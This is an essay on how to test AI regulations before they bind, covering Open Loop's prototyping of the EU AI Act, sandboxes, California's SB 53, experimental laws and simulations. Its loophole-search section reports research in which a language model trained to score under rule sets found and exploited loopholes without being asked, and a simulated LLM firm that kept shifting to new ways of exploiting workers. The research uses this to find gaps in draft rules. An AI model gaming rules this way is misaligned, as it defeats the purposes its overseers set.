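# Testing whether an AI safety rule works before it becomes binding

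## What it means to test an AI rule before it binds

Lawmakers can test an AI rule before anyone faces a penalty for breaking it. Companies can try to comply with a draft, researchers can run experiments on one requirement at a time, regulators can supervise pilots, and AI companies' existing promises can serve as a rough trial of a later law. A rule is binding once breaking it can bring a legal penalty, so a law that a parliament has adopted but that does not yet apply does not count as binding.

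The European Union's AI Act is an early example. Its 2021 draft required the data behind high-risk systems to be "free of errors" and "complete". High-risk systems are those in the categories on which the Act places its heaviest duties, such as hiring or credit scoring. In the summer of 2022, Open Loop, a Meta-supported programme that tries out policies with technology companies, tested this and other parts of the draft with 53 AI companies. Andrade and Zarra (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Act*, reported that the companies thought the two demands impossible to meet, because real data always has gaps and mistakes. The current text, which the European Commission reproduces online as *Article 10*, is less strict and asks for data sets that are "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete".

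The evidence doesn't show that this test repaired a law. The European Parliament had already drafted softer wording when Open Loop asked its questions, and the organisers showed that wording to the participants. The companies rated whether the requirement seemed feasible and wrote comments, but nobody compiled a data set. The companies also had an interest in a lighter rule because it would bind them. Their complaint is plausible on its face, since any large data set contains some errors, but it is an opinion about compliance, which is weaker evidence than a failed attempt to comply.

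### Testing, consulting and checking products

Governments often publish draft laws and ask interested parties for comments. Andrade and Zarra argue that consultation alone is not enough and that lawmakers seldom test laws in practice. The two propose policy prototyping, which means giving a draft rule, or a mock version of one, to the people it would govern and recording how they try to follow it. The broader term "trial compliance exercise" covers any exercise in which firms or assessors produce what a rule would require without risk of a penalty.

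In a test, unlike a consultation, participants perform a task instead of giving a view, and the result can be one that neither they nor the lawmaker expected. By that standard, Open Loop ran a mixture of the two. When participants rated "free of errors" as unfeasible, that was close to consultation. But they also read the draft's definitions of a provider (the party that develops or markets an AI system) and a user (the party that uses it, which the final Act calls the deployer), then assigned those roles to a fictional company that sells a model and a hospital that uses it. Most gave the obvious answer, and several added that the distinction would become less clear if the hospital fed its own data into the model. This exercise was a small test because participants applied a text to a case and gave answers that someone can compare.

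Checking a product against a rule is different from testing the rule itself. An engineer who audits a hiring tool takes the rule as given and learns about the tool. Testing the rule requires a comparison, such as giving the same tool to several assessors to see whether they agree, or giving the same rule to many firms to see where they get stuck. A single failing product is weak evidence against a rule, but if every competent firm fails, or two careful assessors reach opposite verdicts on one tool, the rule's wording may be at fault.

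Regulatory sandboxes test products, but they can also help regulators learn whether a rule works. A sandbox is a scheme in which a firm develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with relief from certain rules. Under the AI Act, the product being tested is the provider's AI system. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) describes testing that follows an agreed plan, either as a supervised simulation or as a limited real-world trial with a sample of users. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a separate paper, notes that the provider remains liable in the real-world trials. A regulator could run such a sandbox for years and learn only about products. Yet the Act also lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of sandboxes, as *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn under the Act, points out. Whether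 regulators learn about the rule presumably depends on whether officials record the problems that the rule itself caused.

### Six questions inside "does it work?"

A rule can work in one sense and fail in another, so it helps to ask six separate questions: whether people can understand the rule, whether they can comply with it, what compliance costs, whether behaviour changes, whether risk falls, and whether the rule resists gaming.

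The best way to measure understanding of a rule is to measure its ambiguity, meaning how much competent readers disagree when they apply it to the same case. Asking people whether the text is clear works less well, since two readers can both find it clear and read it differently. Most Open Loop participants knew their own role under the draft AI Act, yet 45% of those who answered disagreed that a clear line always separates a user from a provider. Ambiguity causes problems even before a rule is enforced. *The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), a paper on regulatory learning, points to a growing number of studies and surveys that link unclear wording in the AI Act to hesitation.

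Whether people can comply with a rule is a separate question from whether they can understand it. The phrase "free of errors" is very easy to understand, which is why the companies could see that they would never meet it.

To comply with a rule, firms need staff time, tools and outside assessors, and regulators need staff to read what the firms send them. Some Open Loop participants doubted that a regulator could use the technical documentation required by the draft Act without hiring many more staff. A trial that counts only the firms' hours leaves out the regulator's costs.

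It is harder to test whether a rule changes behaviour, because a firm can comply by writing up what it already does. Most of the Open Loop companies told researchers that they would assess the risks of their systems even where the Act did not require it. That may not be true, but if it is, a duty to assess risk would change little for them, however smoothly they complied. Measuring a change in behaviour requires a comparison with what similar firms do without the rule.

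A rule's effect on risk is harder still to measure, at least for rare disasters. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose such an incident would occur on average once a decade, and a rule would halve the rate. A one-year trial would then pass without an incident about 90% of the time without the rule and about 95% of the time with it, so a year without incidents would give the legislature almost no evidence that the rule works. More common harms, such as a hiring tool wrongly rejecting applicants, are frequent enough to count, but someone has to count them both with the rule and without it.

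Gaming means meeting the wording or the measure of a rule without serving its purpose. Making a rule more feasible can also make it easier to game. Adding "to the best extent possible" to the data rule makes compliance possible, but it also gives an excuse to a firm that barely tried. One participant in the Open Loop discussion, the legal services firm Tgs Baltic, objected that the data criteria were subjective and so easy to manipulate. Trials are bad at catching gaming because a firm that faces no penalty has little reason to cheat, so one would expect a trial to look honest whether or not the rule has a loophole. The obvious remedy is to ask some participants to look for loopholes.

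Most tests show only whether people can understand a rule, whether they can comply and what complying costs. Organisers can learn this from documents and a few weeks with willing participants. The other three questions require time, a comparison group, or people with a motive to evade the rule. Organisers often set out to test more than the basics. Open Loop's *How we work* lists clarity, effectiveness, the costs of complying and enforcing, the impact on different groups, and unintended consequences. In the 2022 exercise, though, the researchers had no outcome to measure, so they assessed effectiveness by guessing what the legislator wanted from each article and judging from the companies' answers whether the article would achieve it.

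Even a sound answer about a rule's clarity or cost may not hold once the rule binds everyone and a regulator enforces it. A lawmaker ultimately needs to know the extent to which a trial's result will still hold then, which is called carry-over. One reason it may not hold is selection, the difference between those who take part in a trial and all those whom the binding rule would cover. Of Open Loop's 53 companies, 42 had fewer than 50 employees, and most joined after a personal invitation.

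### When a test is possible

A test of a rule can take place while the text is a draft, after adoption but before the duties apply or a regulator can enforce them, or while the practice it would require is still voluntary. The EU AI Act offers examples of testing both a draft and an adopted law. SB 53 grew out of a voluntary practice.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the final law came out in July 2024 and entered into force that August. Its duties apply in stages, which the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* sets out. Bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025. Duties on general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products, have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The duties on high-risk systems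 come last. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU product law already regulates. The amendment was proposed in November 2025 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026), an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of digital laws.

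Testing a draft is useful because lawmakers can still change the wording, but the wording keeps changing regardless of the test, as Open Loop found with the data rule. The draft also leaves out much of the practical detail firms will eventually have to follow, which sits in technical standards that come late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for the high-risk rules had appeared by then. A company that tests a draft is therefore testing the legal text alone, and some of the ambiguity it reports may disappear once the standards exist.

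After a rule is adopted, its text is harder to change, but guidance, standards and the regulator's own habits can still change. For the general-purpose model rules, this period was unusual. For a year, the companies behind the most advanced models had legal duties, including a duty to assess and reduce severe risks, but the Commission could not yet use its powers against them. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes how its AI Office spent the year receiving information from these companies and holding "technical compliance dialogues" with them. Since August 2026, the Commission can also demand access to a model, require safety measures, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Unlike most trials, that year covered every provider of such a model, not only volunteers. But the companies also knew when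 the fines would start, so their conduct may owe as much to the coming penalties as to the rule itself, and it is hard to separate the two effects.

The remaining opportunity to test a rule comes before it is law, when companies publicly promise to follow it voluntarily. The most important of these voluntary commitments in AI concern safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. California's legislature treated these frameworks as a trial of sorts. In the opening findings of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it noted that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. It concluded that reporting should be mandatory. The voluntary period had shown that companies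 can write such documents, and that some write thinner ones than others when the law doesn't require them. It could not show how a reluctant company would respond to a legal requirement, which might be to write a framework so loose that the company could never break it.

SB 53 became law in September 2025 and has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), it covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. The law's supporters also see it as a source of evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave society exposed.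 They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose what later lawmakers will need to know. Passing a modest rule and learning from how it works in practice is as much an alternative to advance testing as a complement to it.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

A pilot evaluation regime is a trial run of the testing of AI models or systems that a rule might later require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which set out principles that SB 53 draws on, recommends filling the gaps left by isolated experiments with modelling, simulation and comparison with historical cases. In the table, "yes" means the method suits the question, "partly" means it addresses the question only for a narrow group, in an artificial setting or through a stand-in measure, and "no" means it normally leaves the question open.

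| Kind of evidence | Understand? | Comply? | Cost? | Behaviour changes? | Risk falls? | Resists gaming? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy prototyping | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Controlled experiment on one requirement | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Draft law applied to real systems on paper | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Cost estimate | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
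| Sandbox or government pilot | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Pilot evaluation regime | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Record of voluntary commitments | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Historical comparison or simulation | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

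## Why a trial can mislead: theory and simulation

A rule may work differently once it is binding than it did in a trial, because the firms involved, their incentives and the help they receive all change when a regulator can issue fines. Some of these changes make the rule look more effective in the trial than it will be, and others make it look less effective, so lawmakers can't correct for them by discounting every result by the same amount.

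### Where a trial and a binding rule differ

Firms and people that volunteer for a trial differ from those that don't. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) gives the example of a job-skills programme. People who sign up may be more disciplined than other low-skilled workers, and researchers can't adjust for discipline because they can't observe it. The AI counterpart is a firm that already has a compliance team and a product it is happy to show a regulator. Joining can also benefit a firm financially. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) cites a study in which firms in the UK's sandbox raised significantly more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. Selection therefore usually makes compliance look easier than it will be. The bias reverses if most volunteers want to show that the rule is unworkable.

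The lack of a penalty in a trial hides gaming and also reduces firms' effort to comply. A firm that risks nothing by giving up may declare a requirement impossible after an afternoon's work, even though it would have found a way to comply under threat of a fine. A trial without penalties can therefore underestimate both how much firms will evade a rule and how feasible it is to comply.

Participants may also change their behavior because they know they are being watched. Social scientists call this the Hawthorne effect, after a factory near Chicago where output rose briefly after almost any change in the lighting (researchers still dispute whether the experiment itself was the cause). Observed firms probably take more care than they would in an ordinary year, which makes the rule look more effective than it is. But if firms in a comparison group hear about the trial and also take more care,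 the rule's measured benefit shrinks.

Abramowicz and colleagues warn that businesses may report misleading data to influence the final rule. They worry less when many businesses take part, because each then has little effect on the result, but only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models. A company that wants a lighter rule will exaggerate its costs, while a large company that expects the rule to hurt smaller rivals might understate the costs. Officials who run a pilot may also want it to succeed, a problem that researchers have studied in China's policy experiments.

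Trial organisers tend to give participants extra help, such as templates, workshops and direct access to the people who wrote the rule. A regulator can't give thousands of firms the same help, so the trial makes the rule look clearer and cheaper to follow than most firms will find it.

A short trial overstates the lasting cost of a rule and understates how much firms will game it. When American utilities tested electricity prices that varied by time of day, critics objected that the trials understated how far people could adapt, because customers in a longer trial would have bought appliances to help them shift their use. Similarly, a firm's first risk assessment under a new AI rule will cost more than its fifth. But firms also get better at evasion with practice, and a few weeks is too short for consultants to work out the cheapest documents that will pass.

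A small trial also doesn't change the surrounding market. Abramowicz and colleagues imagine a government that exempts a random 1% of adults from the minimum wage. Employers might not change how they hire for so few workers, and the experiment would then reveal little about abolishing the minimum wage for everyone. Similarly, a trial with a few dozen AI firms won't create a compliance software industry, which could lower costs, or a queue for the few qualified auditors, which could raise them.

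### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a rule will cover 100 firms, each of which can comply for real or only on paper. Real compliance costs €20,000 more than paper compliance for 20 of the firms and €160,000 more for the other 80. A voluntary trial offers a reputational benefit worth €50,000 to any firm that really complies, and the organisers check closely enough that paper compliance earns nothing. The 20 low-cost firms each gain €30,000 by joining, while the other 80 stay away because they would each lose €110,000. The organisers therefore observe 100% compliance among the 20 participants.

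The rule then becomes binding, with a fine of €1 million for paper compliance. If the regulator detects paper compliance 10% of the time, the expected penalty is €100,000. That is more than €20,000 and less than €160,000, so the same 20 firms comply and the other 80 produce paperwork. If the regulator detects it 20% of the time, the expected penalty is €200,000 and all 100 firms comply.

| Situation | Firms taking part | Firms really complying | Compliance rate |
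|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary trial | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Compulsory trial without fines | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Binding rule, 10% detection | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Binding rule, 20% detection | 100 | 100 | 100% |

Forcing all 100 firms into the trial removes the selection problem, but the result still matches only one of the two binding outcomes, and only by chance. Compliance under the binding rule depends on whether detection is above or below 16%, the point at which the expected fine equals €160,000. Neither trial provides information about detection. The example assumes that firms care only about money and that the reputational benefit disappears once everyone must comply. Keeping the benefit would change little at 10% detection, because €150,000 is still less than €160,000.

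A trial could still help here if its organisers measured costs instead of compliance rates. A lawmaker who knew the €160,000 figure could work out how much detection the rule needs, but the firms with that cost didn't volunteer for the trial.

### Making the trial itself a law

One response is to give the trial legal force. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, defines an experimental law as a temporary measure that tests a new policy on a limited area or group and ends with an evaluation. It can suspend existing rules for part of the population, or let several local governments each try their own rules. Brookings' *Experimenting with experimentation* argues that a fixed period would also suit lawmakers who fear being blamed for a mistake that lasts years. An experimental law can require firms to take part and impose fines if they don't comply, which removes two of the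 biggest differences between a trial and a binding rule. Firms still know the law will expire, so they may not invest as they would under a permanent one.

European lawyers long distrusted such laws because they seemed to conflict with legal certainty and equal treatment. Ranchordas replies that legal certainty requires people to know which rules apply to them, and that they can know this even if the rules change. On equal treatment, she relies on an opinion in the *Arcelor* case by Advocate General Maduro, an adviser to the EU's top court. He accepted that a legislative experiment has to treat some firms differently from others, and considered this permissible if the experiment is temporary and follows objective criteria.

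Governments often fail to meet those conditions. In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, reviewed France's experimental laws and found unclear or contradictory objectives and badly chosen samples. Authorities had sometimes cut an experiment short and extended the policy to everyone before evaluating it. An experiment like that gives lawmakers little evidence, even though it is legally a test.

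Abramowicz and colleagues go further and want governments to assign firms to different rules at random. When firms choose their own rule, the comparison resembles a drug study in which patients choose between the medicine and the placebo. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody can measure. Firms will know which rule they are under, so there is no equivalent of a placebo. This matters less than in medicine, because lawmakers want to learn how people behave when they know the law.

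One objection to randomising a rule is that two identical competitors would face different legal duties because of a coin toss. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked "checkerboard" laws on similar grounds, using the example of an abortion ban that covers only women born in even years. He argued that a state passing such a law as a compromise must rely on a principle to justify one half and reject the same principle to justify the other. Abramowicz and colleagues answer that a single principle, the need for information, justifies both halves of a randomised experiment. Every firm also starts with the same chance of receiving either rule. They cite an American appeals court ruling, *Aguayo v. Richardson*, in which Judge Friendly wrote that equal protection doesn't force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting statewide. They accept that the justification lasts only while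 the answer is uncertain, which rules out a randomised trial of parachutes, for example, because parachutes are already known to work.

This reply is fairly convincing for a rule about documenting hiring tools, for example, because there are many firms and a bad assignment does limited harm. It is much weaker for rules against catastrophic risks, because a disaster at a company in the lenient group could hurt people everywhere. A sample of five or ten developers is also too small to show an effect.

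Asking firms for consent would avoid the fairness objection, but governments could then test only deregulation, because firms will volunteer for a rule lighter than the current one and refuse a stricter one. Abramowicz and colleagues call this a one-way ratchet. Sandboxes that offer relief from existing rules are an example.

They also suggest that legislatures could write laws whose content depends automatically on the experiment's result. Rival parties might both agree to this, since each expects the evidence to favour its side. But with only a few AI developers in the experiment, each developer would have a strong incentive to distort the result, because it would automatically determine the law.

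### Uncertainty that no trial can remove

Even a well-designed experiment would leave part of a rule's meaning open. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) argues that lawmakers can't fully remove legal uncertainty in advance and that, within reasonable bounds, they need some of it to learn.

Their argument starts from the general language of the EU AI Act, which has to cover systems that nobody has built yet. Firms, regulators and standards bodies must turn a word such as "robustness" into a test that an engineer can run. They do this by arguing over particular systems, and their attempts produce evidence about the rule that its drafters didn't have. If a standards body fixes detailed thresholds too early, firms may comply only formally, and the thresholds will become outdated as the technology changes. The "bathtub" in the title is a diagram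 by the sociologist James Coleman. Applied to the Act, it shows legal pressure moving down from the European Commission to firms, and experience moving back up through intermediaries such as regulators and standards bodies.

Deckenbrunnen and colleagues say that certainty remains the long-term aim and that their argument is no excuse for leaving rules deliberately unclear. They also acknowledge the danger of regulatory capture, in which companies with more money and expertise steer the interpretation of the rules towards whatever is cheapest for them.

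The claim that some uncertainty is unavoidable seems right, since no regulator can specify a test for every future system, but the claim that it is useful has less support. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues reason from how the Act's institutions fit together and don't compare rules left open with rules settled early. Any hesitation that unclear wording causes also hurts firms, while the regulator gets much of the benefit. A small company that guesses wrong about what "robustness" means may have to rebuild its product.

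Their argument also covers only uncertainty about what a requirement means, not uncertainty about whether or when it will apply. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and considers it less stable for that reason. The Act itself requires sandbox reports to recommend changes to it where relevant. The amendments of July 2026 expanded real-world testing, moved the deadline for national sandboxes to August 2027 and postponed the high-risk duties. Two parties who disagree about what "robustness" means can work out an answer together, but a firm that prepared for the old deadline learned nothing useful from the delay and paid earlier than its competitors.

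A wrong guess about a rule's meaning does the least damage before fines begin, but that is also when firms have the least reason to look hard for the right answer. Someone running a trial should therefore record whether participants still disagree after discussing the case with a regulator, because disagreement that an hour's discussion resolves is a much smaller defect than disagreement that persists.

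### Simulating the players

Simulations replace real firms with role-players, equations or language models. They can include penalties and evasion, which voluntary trials lack, but only in the form their designers give them.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws lessons from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise that began as a free-form game in 2018 and became more structured in 2019. Players represent the United States, China and developers such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build radically transformative AI. One lesson is that governments and the public will keep reacting to the previous generation of AI unless they control the pace of development or invest in anticipating what comes next. This is relevant to when lawmakers should act, but it is not evidence about how to word a rule. Players may also partly be rediscovering assumptions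 that the designers built into the game.

Game-theoretic models are narrower, and their assumptions are explicit. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts the system for a particular use. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies, with strict penalties, and the companies then decide how much to invest in performance and safety. In the model, a weak minimum imposed only on the specialist can leave the final product less safe than no rule would. The likely reason is that the creator can cut its safety work and leave the specialist to reach the minimum. A trial with a few specialists would probably miss this, because the creator wouldn't change its investment for so few customers.

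Other researchers use language models as the players. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) have them play a game about AI regulation. In *Law in Silico*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated four months in a small town, with a language model playing one company and three workers. The company tried to maximise profit, and whenever the simulated legislature closed one way of exploiting the workers, it moved to another that the law didn't yet cover. Workers scored 67.5 on a welfare index when laws could develop and 58.8 when there was no legal system. That gap could easily be due to chance, because each version was run only six times and the results varied widely between runs.

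Wang and colleagues also compared their simulation with real data, a check that policy simulations badly need. They gave 10,000 simulated people a chance to commit a crime and compared the results with official crime rates in four countries. For assault in one developed country, the model Qwen2.5 produced a rate of 0.25%, against a real rate of 0.26%. Llama 3.3 produced 12% for the same country, about 46 times the real rate. This error can't be explained by unreported crime, which is how Wang and colleagues account for high simulated rates in developing countries. In tests with Qwen2.5 on the same country, no simulated person offended once serious consequences seemed likely, whereas real people do. If simulated firms responded this strongly to penalties, a binding rule would look far more effective than it is.

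Simulations can also rank policies before anyone drafts a rule. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) combines language-model estimates of how much each policy would reduce harm with ordinary people's preferences and experts' views on cost. Weighting all three equally selects only a few cheap and popular policies, while prioritizing harm reduction selects many. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how the criteria are weighted, which is a value judgment that simulation can't settle.

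### Searching a draft for loopholes

Searching for loopholes may be the most promising use of simulation, because cooperative volunteers are bad at finding them. People can also search by hand. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways firms could reduce their burden under the AI Act through "avoision", conduct on the border between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. It groups the strategies by whether a firm's activities fall within the Act at all, whether an exemption applies, and whether the activities land in a category with heavier duties. The list shows drafters where to check for loopholes, but not how many firms would use each strategy.

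Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, automated the search for loopholes and compared the results with real amendments. They took 32 real sets of rules, removed later amendments that had closed loopholes, and trained a language model to score well under the older versions. A second model scored each plan by simulating its consequences. Nobody told the first model to look for loopholes. Each time it found one, the system patched it and the search continued. The model rediscovered 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed, and 91% of its strategies matched one of them. Under an airline's ticket conditions, a single plan touched on nine of the ten later amendments, including one against booking a cheaper ticket to a farther city and getting off at the stopover.

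The matching looks reasonably reliable, since the automated judge agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 cases. A bigger worry is that the loopholes were already public, so the model may have remembered some of them from its original training. Sampling many answers from the model without the special training found 54% of them. Liu and colleagues also wrote rules for 20 fictional worlds and planted loopholes in them. The specially trained model found 52% of these, which memory of real cases can't easily explain, but plain sampling found 61%. Language models can evidently find loopholes in unfamiliar rules, but whether the special training helps is less clear.

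Making the penalties in the scoring up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but barely reduced the number that the model eventually found. When Liu and colleagues extended five of the searches from 10 rounds to 100, new loopholes kept appearing, often because a patch had blocked a particular wording but left the underlying trick intact. A search before adoption can therefore improve a draft without showing that it is safe from gaming. Liu and colleagues treat the output as hypotheses that human experts must check.

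Simpler tools only flag suspicious text. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) used a language model to find 312 ambiguities in 20 Greek laws, most often vague terms such as "reasonable timeframe". On five of the laws, repeated runs gave nearly the same mix of problems. This consistency doesn't show that the model was right, and nobody checked whether competent readers would in fact disagree about those phrases. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) instead translates tax law into formal rules that a computer can search. This method exposed a loophole in a test case, but language models at the time were too poor at the translation for wider use. Safety rules would be even harder to translate because no formula defines a word like "appropriate".

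### What would validate a simulation

Some researchers use simulations to guide later studies rather than to predict outcomes. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates the companies and organisations involved in testing AI models to identify which actors and information gaps matter. This is a modest use, and it requires only that real studies follow.

A simulation meant to predict how firms will respond needs a harder test. Researchers could run it on a draft rule, publish its predictions before the rule binds, and then compare them with what firms do, counting both the predicted loopholes that nobody used and those the simulation missed. They could do this with the AI Act's high-risk duties, the first of which won't apply until December 2027. For a quicker check, they could test a loophole search on rules that lawmakers amended after the model's training ended, so that the amendments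 weren't in its training data. For the problem in the worked example, researchers would need to find a regulator that changed its inspection rate or the size of its fines, and see whether the simulated firms changed their behaviour by about as much as the real ones did.

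## Policy prototyping: companies try out a draft law

Policy prototyping uses real firms instead of simulated ones, which can only behave as their designers allow. Open Loop has run many such trials and describes its trial of the EU AI Act as the largest to date.

The organisers first choose a few provisions, since volunteers will rarely work through a whole statute. They copy the text from the draft law or, if no draft exists, write a mock law. Then they recruit companies. For the AI Act trial, Open Loop looked for companies that operated in the EU and developed AI products the Act might cover. The organisers turn each provision into tasks, such as rating whether a requirement is feasible, assigning legal roles to the parties in a story, or carrying out a procedure on the company's own product. They collect the answers and any documents, ask follow-up questions, and recommend changes to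 lawmakers.

The task largely determines what the trial can show. Writing a document shows a company how long the work takes and gives a lawyer something to check, whereas a company's statement that it could write one is only a prediction. Open Loop has run trials of both kinds.

### Ten companies assess their own products

The Commission hadn't yet proposed the AI Act in 2020, so Open Loop wrote its own prototype law. It required companies to assess the risks of AI and automated decision-making, and a playbook explained how. Open Loop's *Automated Decision Impact Assessment (ADIA)* describes how ten European AI businesses spent four weeks applying the framework to their own projects, as part of a programme that ran from September to November.

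The companies said the assessment was useful for identifying and reducing risks they might otherwise have missed. The programme recommended more detailed instructions, a definition of the risks the law covers, a clear classification of the parties involved, and guidance for cases where two social values conflict. These recommendations deserve some weight because the companies had tried to follow the procedure. The evidence that the assessments reduced risk is weaker because it rests on the companies' reports about their own work.

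Open Loop also concluded that this approach was more flexible and practicable than prescriptive regulation. The sprint couldn't establish that, because the companies tried only one approach. For a fair comparison, Open Loop would have needed to give a similar group a prescriptive rule and see which group found more of the serious risks, and at what cost.

### Fifty-three companies read the draft AI Act

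The 2022 trial was much larger but required less of each company. Over three weeks in June and July, 62 people from 53 companies answered questions and held discussions on a closed online forum, writing 2,966 posts. Estonia's government and Malta's digital innovation authority were partners. The tasks covered the draft's definitions (Article 3), risk management (Article 9), data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14), and an optional activity covered sandboxes. Most participants found the selected provisions clear and feasible overall, but answers to individual tasks were more mixed.

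In the first task, participants read the definitions and picked the roles that fitted their company. Of 49 respondents, 23 chose provider alone and 9 chose both provider and user. Participants seemed to find this easy, but Andrade and Zarra acknowledge that they didn't check whether the choices were correct. A confident but wrong choice would therefore have counted as evidence that the definitions were clear.

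The 45% who said that providers and users are not always distinct had a practical point, because many AI products contain models from other companies. One business can therefore be both a provider to its customers and a user of its suppliers' systems. Customers may also help build the product by supplying training data or setting requirements.

The exercise on roles probably made this problem look worse, because it gave participants only the definitions in Article 3 of the draft. They worried about what would happen if a hospital changed the purpose of a model it had bought. Article 28 covered that case by giving the provider's duties to a user that changed a high-risk system's intended purpose or substantially modified the system. Article 28 didn't settle every case of joint development, but a lawyer advising the hospital would have read it.

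In a harder scenario, an online retailer hires a consultancy to build a model for selecting job candidates. The consultancy uses an open-source framework from a social technology company and data from a marketing company, and the model is biased against women. Participants disagreed about who was liable. They named the retailer most often, then the consultancy, and some blamed the data supplier or wanted to divide the liability. This disagreement is weak evidence about the draft's clarity, because the draft didn't set out who must compensate whom. Some participants asked whether the Act should regulate liability at all, and the Commission made separate proposals on the subject that year.

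On risk management, most of the 45 respondents said they understood "known and foreseeable risks". When the organisers asked for examples, the companies mostly gave causes, such as biased data or a poorly performing model, and said less about the possible effects on people. This is one of the trial's better findings because it is based on how the companies used the phrase rather than on whether they thought they understood it. An assessment that lists only "biased data" could miss how serious the harm might be, since biased data can lead to a poor film recommendation or a wrongful arrest.

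Another exercise described a face-matching app intended for the police, which investors and clients later used on dates and at parties. Most participants thought the developer could have foreseen this, but they already knew from the question what had gone wrong, which makes almost any misuse seem predictable. They were less sure about their own products. LearnerShape, which builds infrastructure for other companies' applications, said many of the uses were difficult to foresee.

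The trial's question about a tool that predicts reoffending came closer to measuring ambiguity. The draft allowed some "residual" risk to remain if the provider judged it acceptable. Some participants would accept a small bias if the tool outperformed humans or if defendants could appeal. Others would accept no risk in sentencing decisions made without a human. Competent readers reached conflicting answers when they applied the same wording to the same case, and a provider and a regulator could easily do the same.

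The companies thought it much more feasible to make data relevant and representative than complete or error-free, although they didn't know how to measure relevance or representativeness. Wayve, which develops self-driving technology, pointed out that a data set that is complete for one context may not suit another. Participants were divided over Parliament's softer wording. It reduced the burden, but they couldn't tell how much effort would count as the best possible.

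Many companies were unsure what to write in their technical documentation. Annex IV of the draft listed what a provider had to record about a high-risk system, and the 40 respondents split evenly on whether they understood how much detail to give about the system's development. One item asked for photographs or illustrations of a product's external features and internal layout, which made little sense to companies selling software. Companies that built on another company's pre-trained model often had no access to information about its training. Gossik, a Swiss company, thought it was impossible to list every design assumption, because developers make so many without noticing.

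Andrade and Zarra wrote that they had tested whether participants could draw up this documentation, but they asked the companies only how confident they felt about describing their systems and whether they understood the instructions. The companies feared too much work, but the exercise didn't have them do that work and record the hours. A short consultation with a lawyer might have cleared up some of the confusion, and other problems might have appeared only once an engineer started writing the documentation.

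On transparency and human oversight, participants wanted people with little technical skill to be able to use AI products, but expected those overseeing the products to have at least average skill. Andrade and Zarra concluded that the draft should distinguish more clearly between these roles. A doctor who relies on a prediction may need an explanation of that one result, while a hospital's risk manager needs to know how accurate the system is across many patients.

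The number of answers also fell as the exercise went on, from 53 on data quality to about 40 on documentation and 36 on the skill needed for oversight. If the people who found the text hardest were more likely to stop answering, the later results make the draft look clearer than it was.

### Producing the documents

In *From Policy to Practice* (2025), Ooms, Cools and colleagues ran workshops on the AI Act's human-oversight requirements, where participants from companies and civil society and technical experts drafted compliance documents. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues describe four phases, beginning with mapping the uses and technical properties of AI systems and ending with the drafting. The drafts served as prototypes for checking whether people could put the legal requirements into practice.

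Participants found the vague wording a problem, but they also valued its flexibility, because it let people with different perspectives shape the documents. Companies that only rate a text may be less likely to notice this advantage. Someone judging whether a rule is feasible mostly sees a word like "appropriate" as a chance to guess wrong, while someone drafting a procedure for a particular system can use the word to fit the procedure to that system. Regulators should still treat this support for flexibility with some caution, because a company that is free to define good oversight can choose an undemanding definition.

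Even a finished document can't show that human oversight works. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests of whether oversight is effective in a particular setting. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that the person in charge has been trained, but controlled experiments are needed to find out whether that person will notice a bad output in time to press the button.

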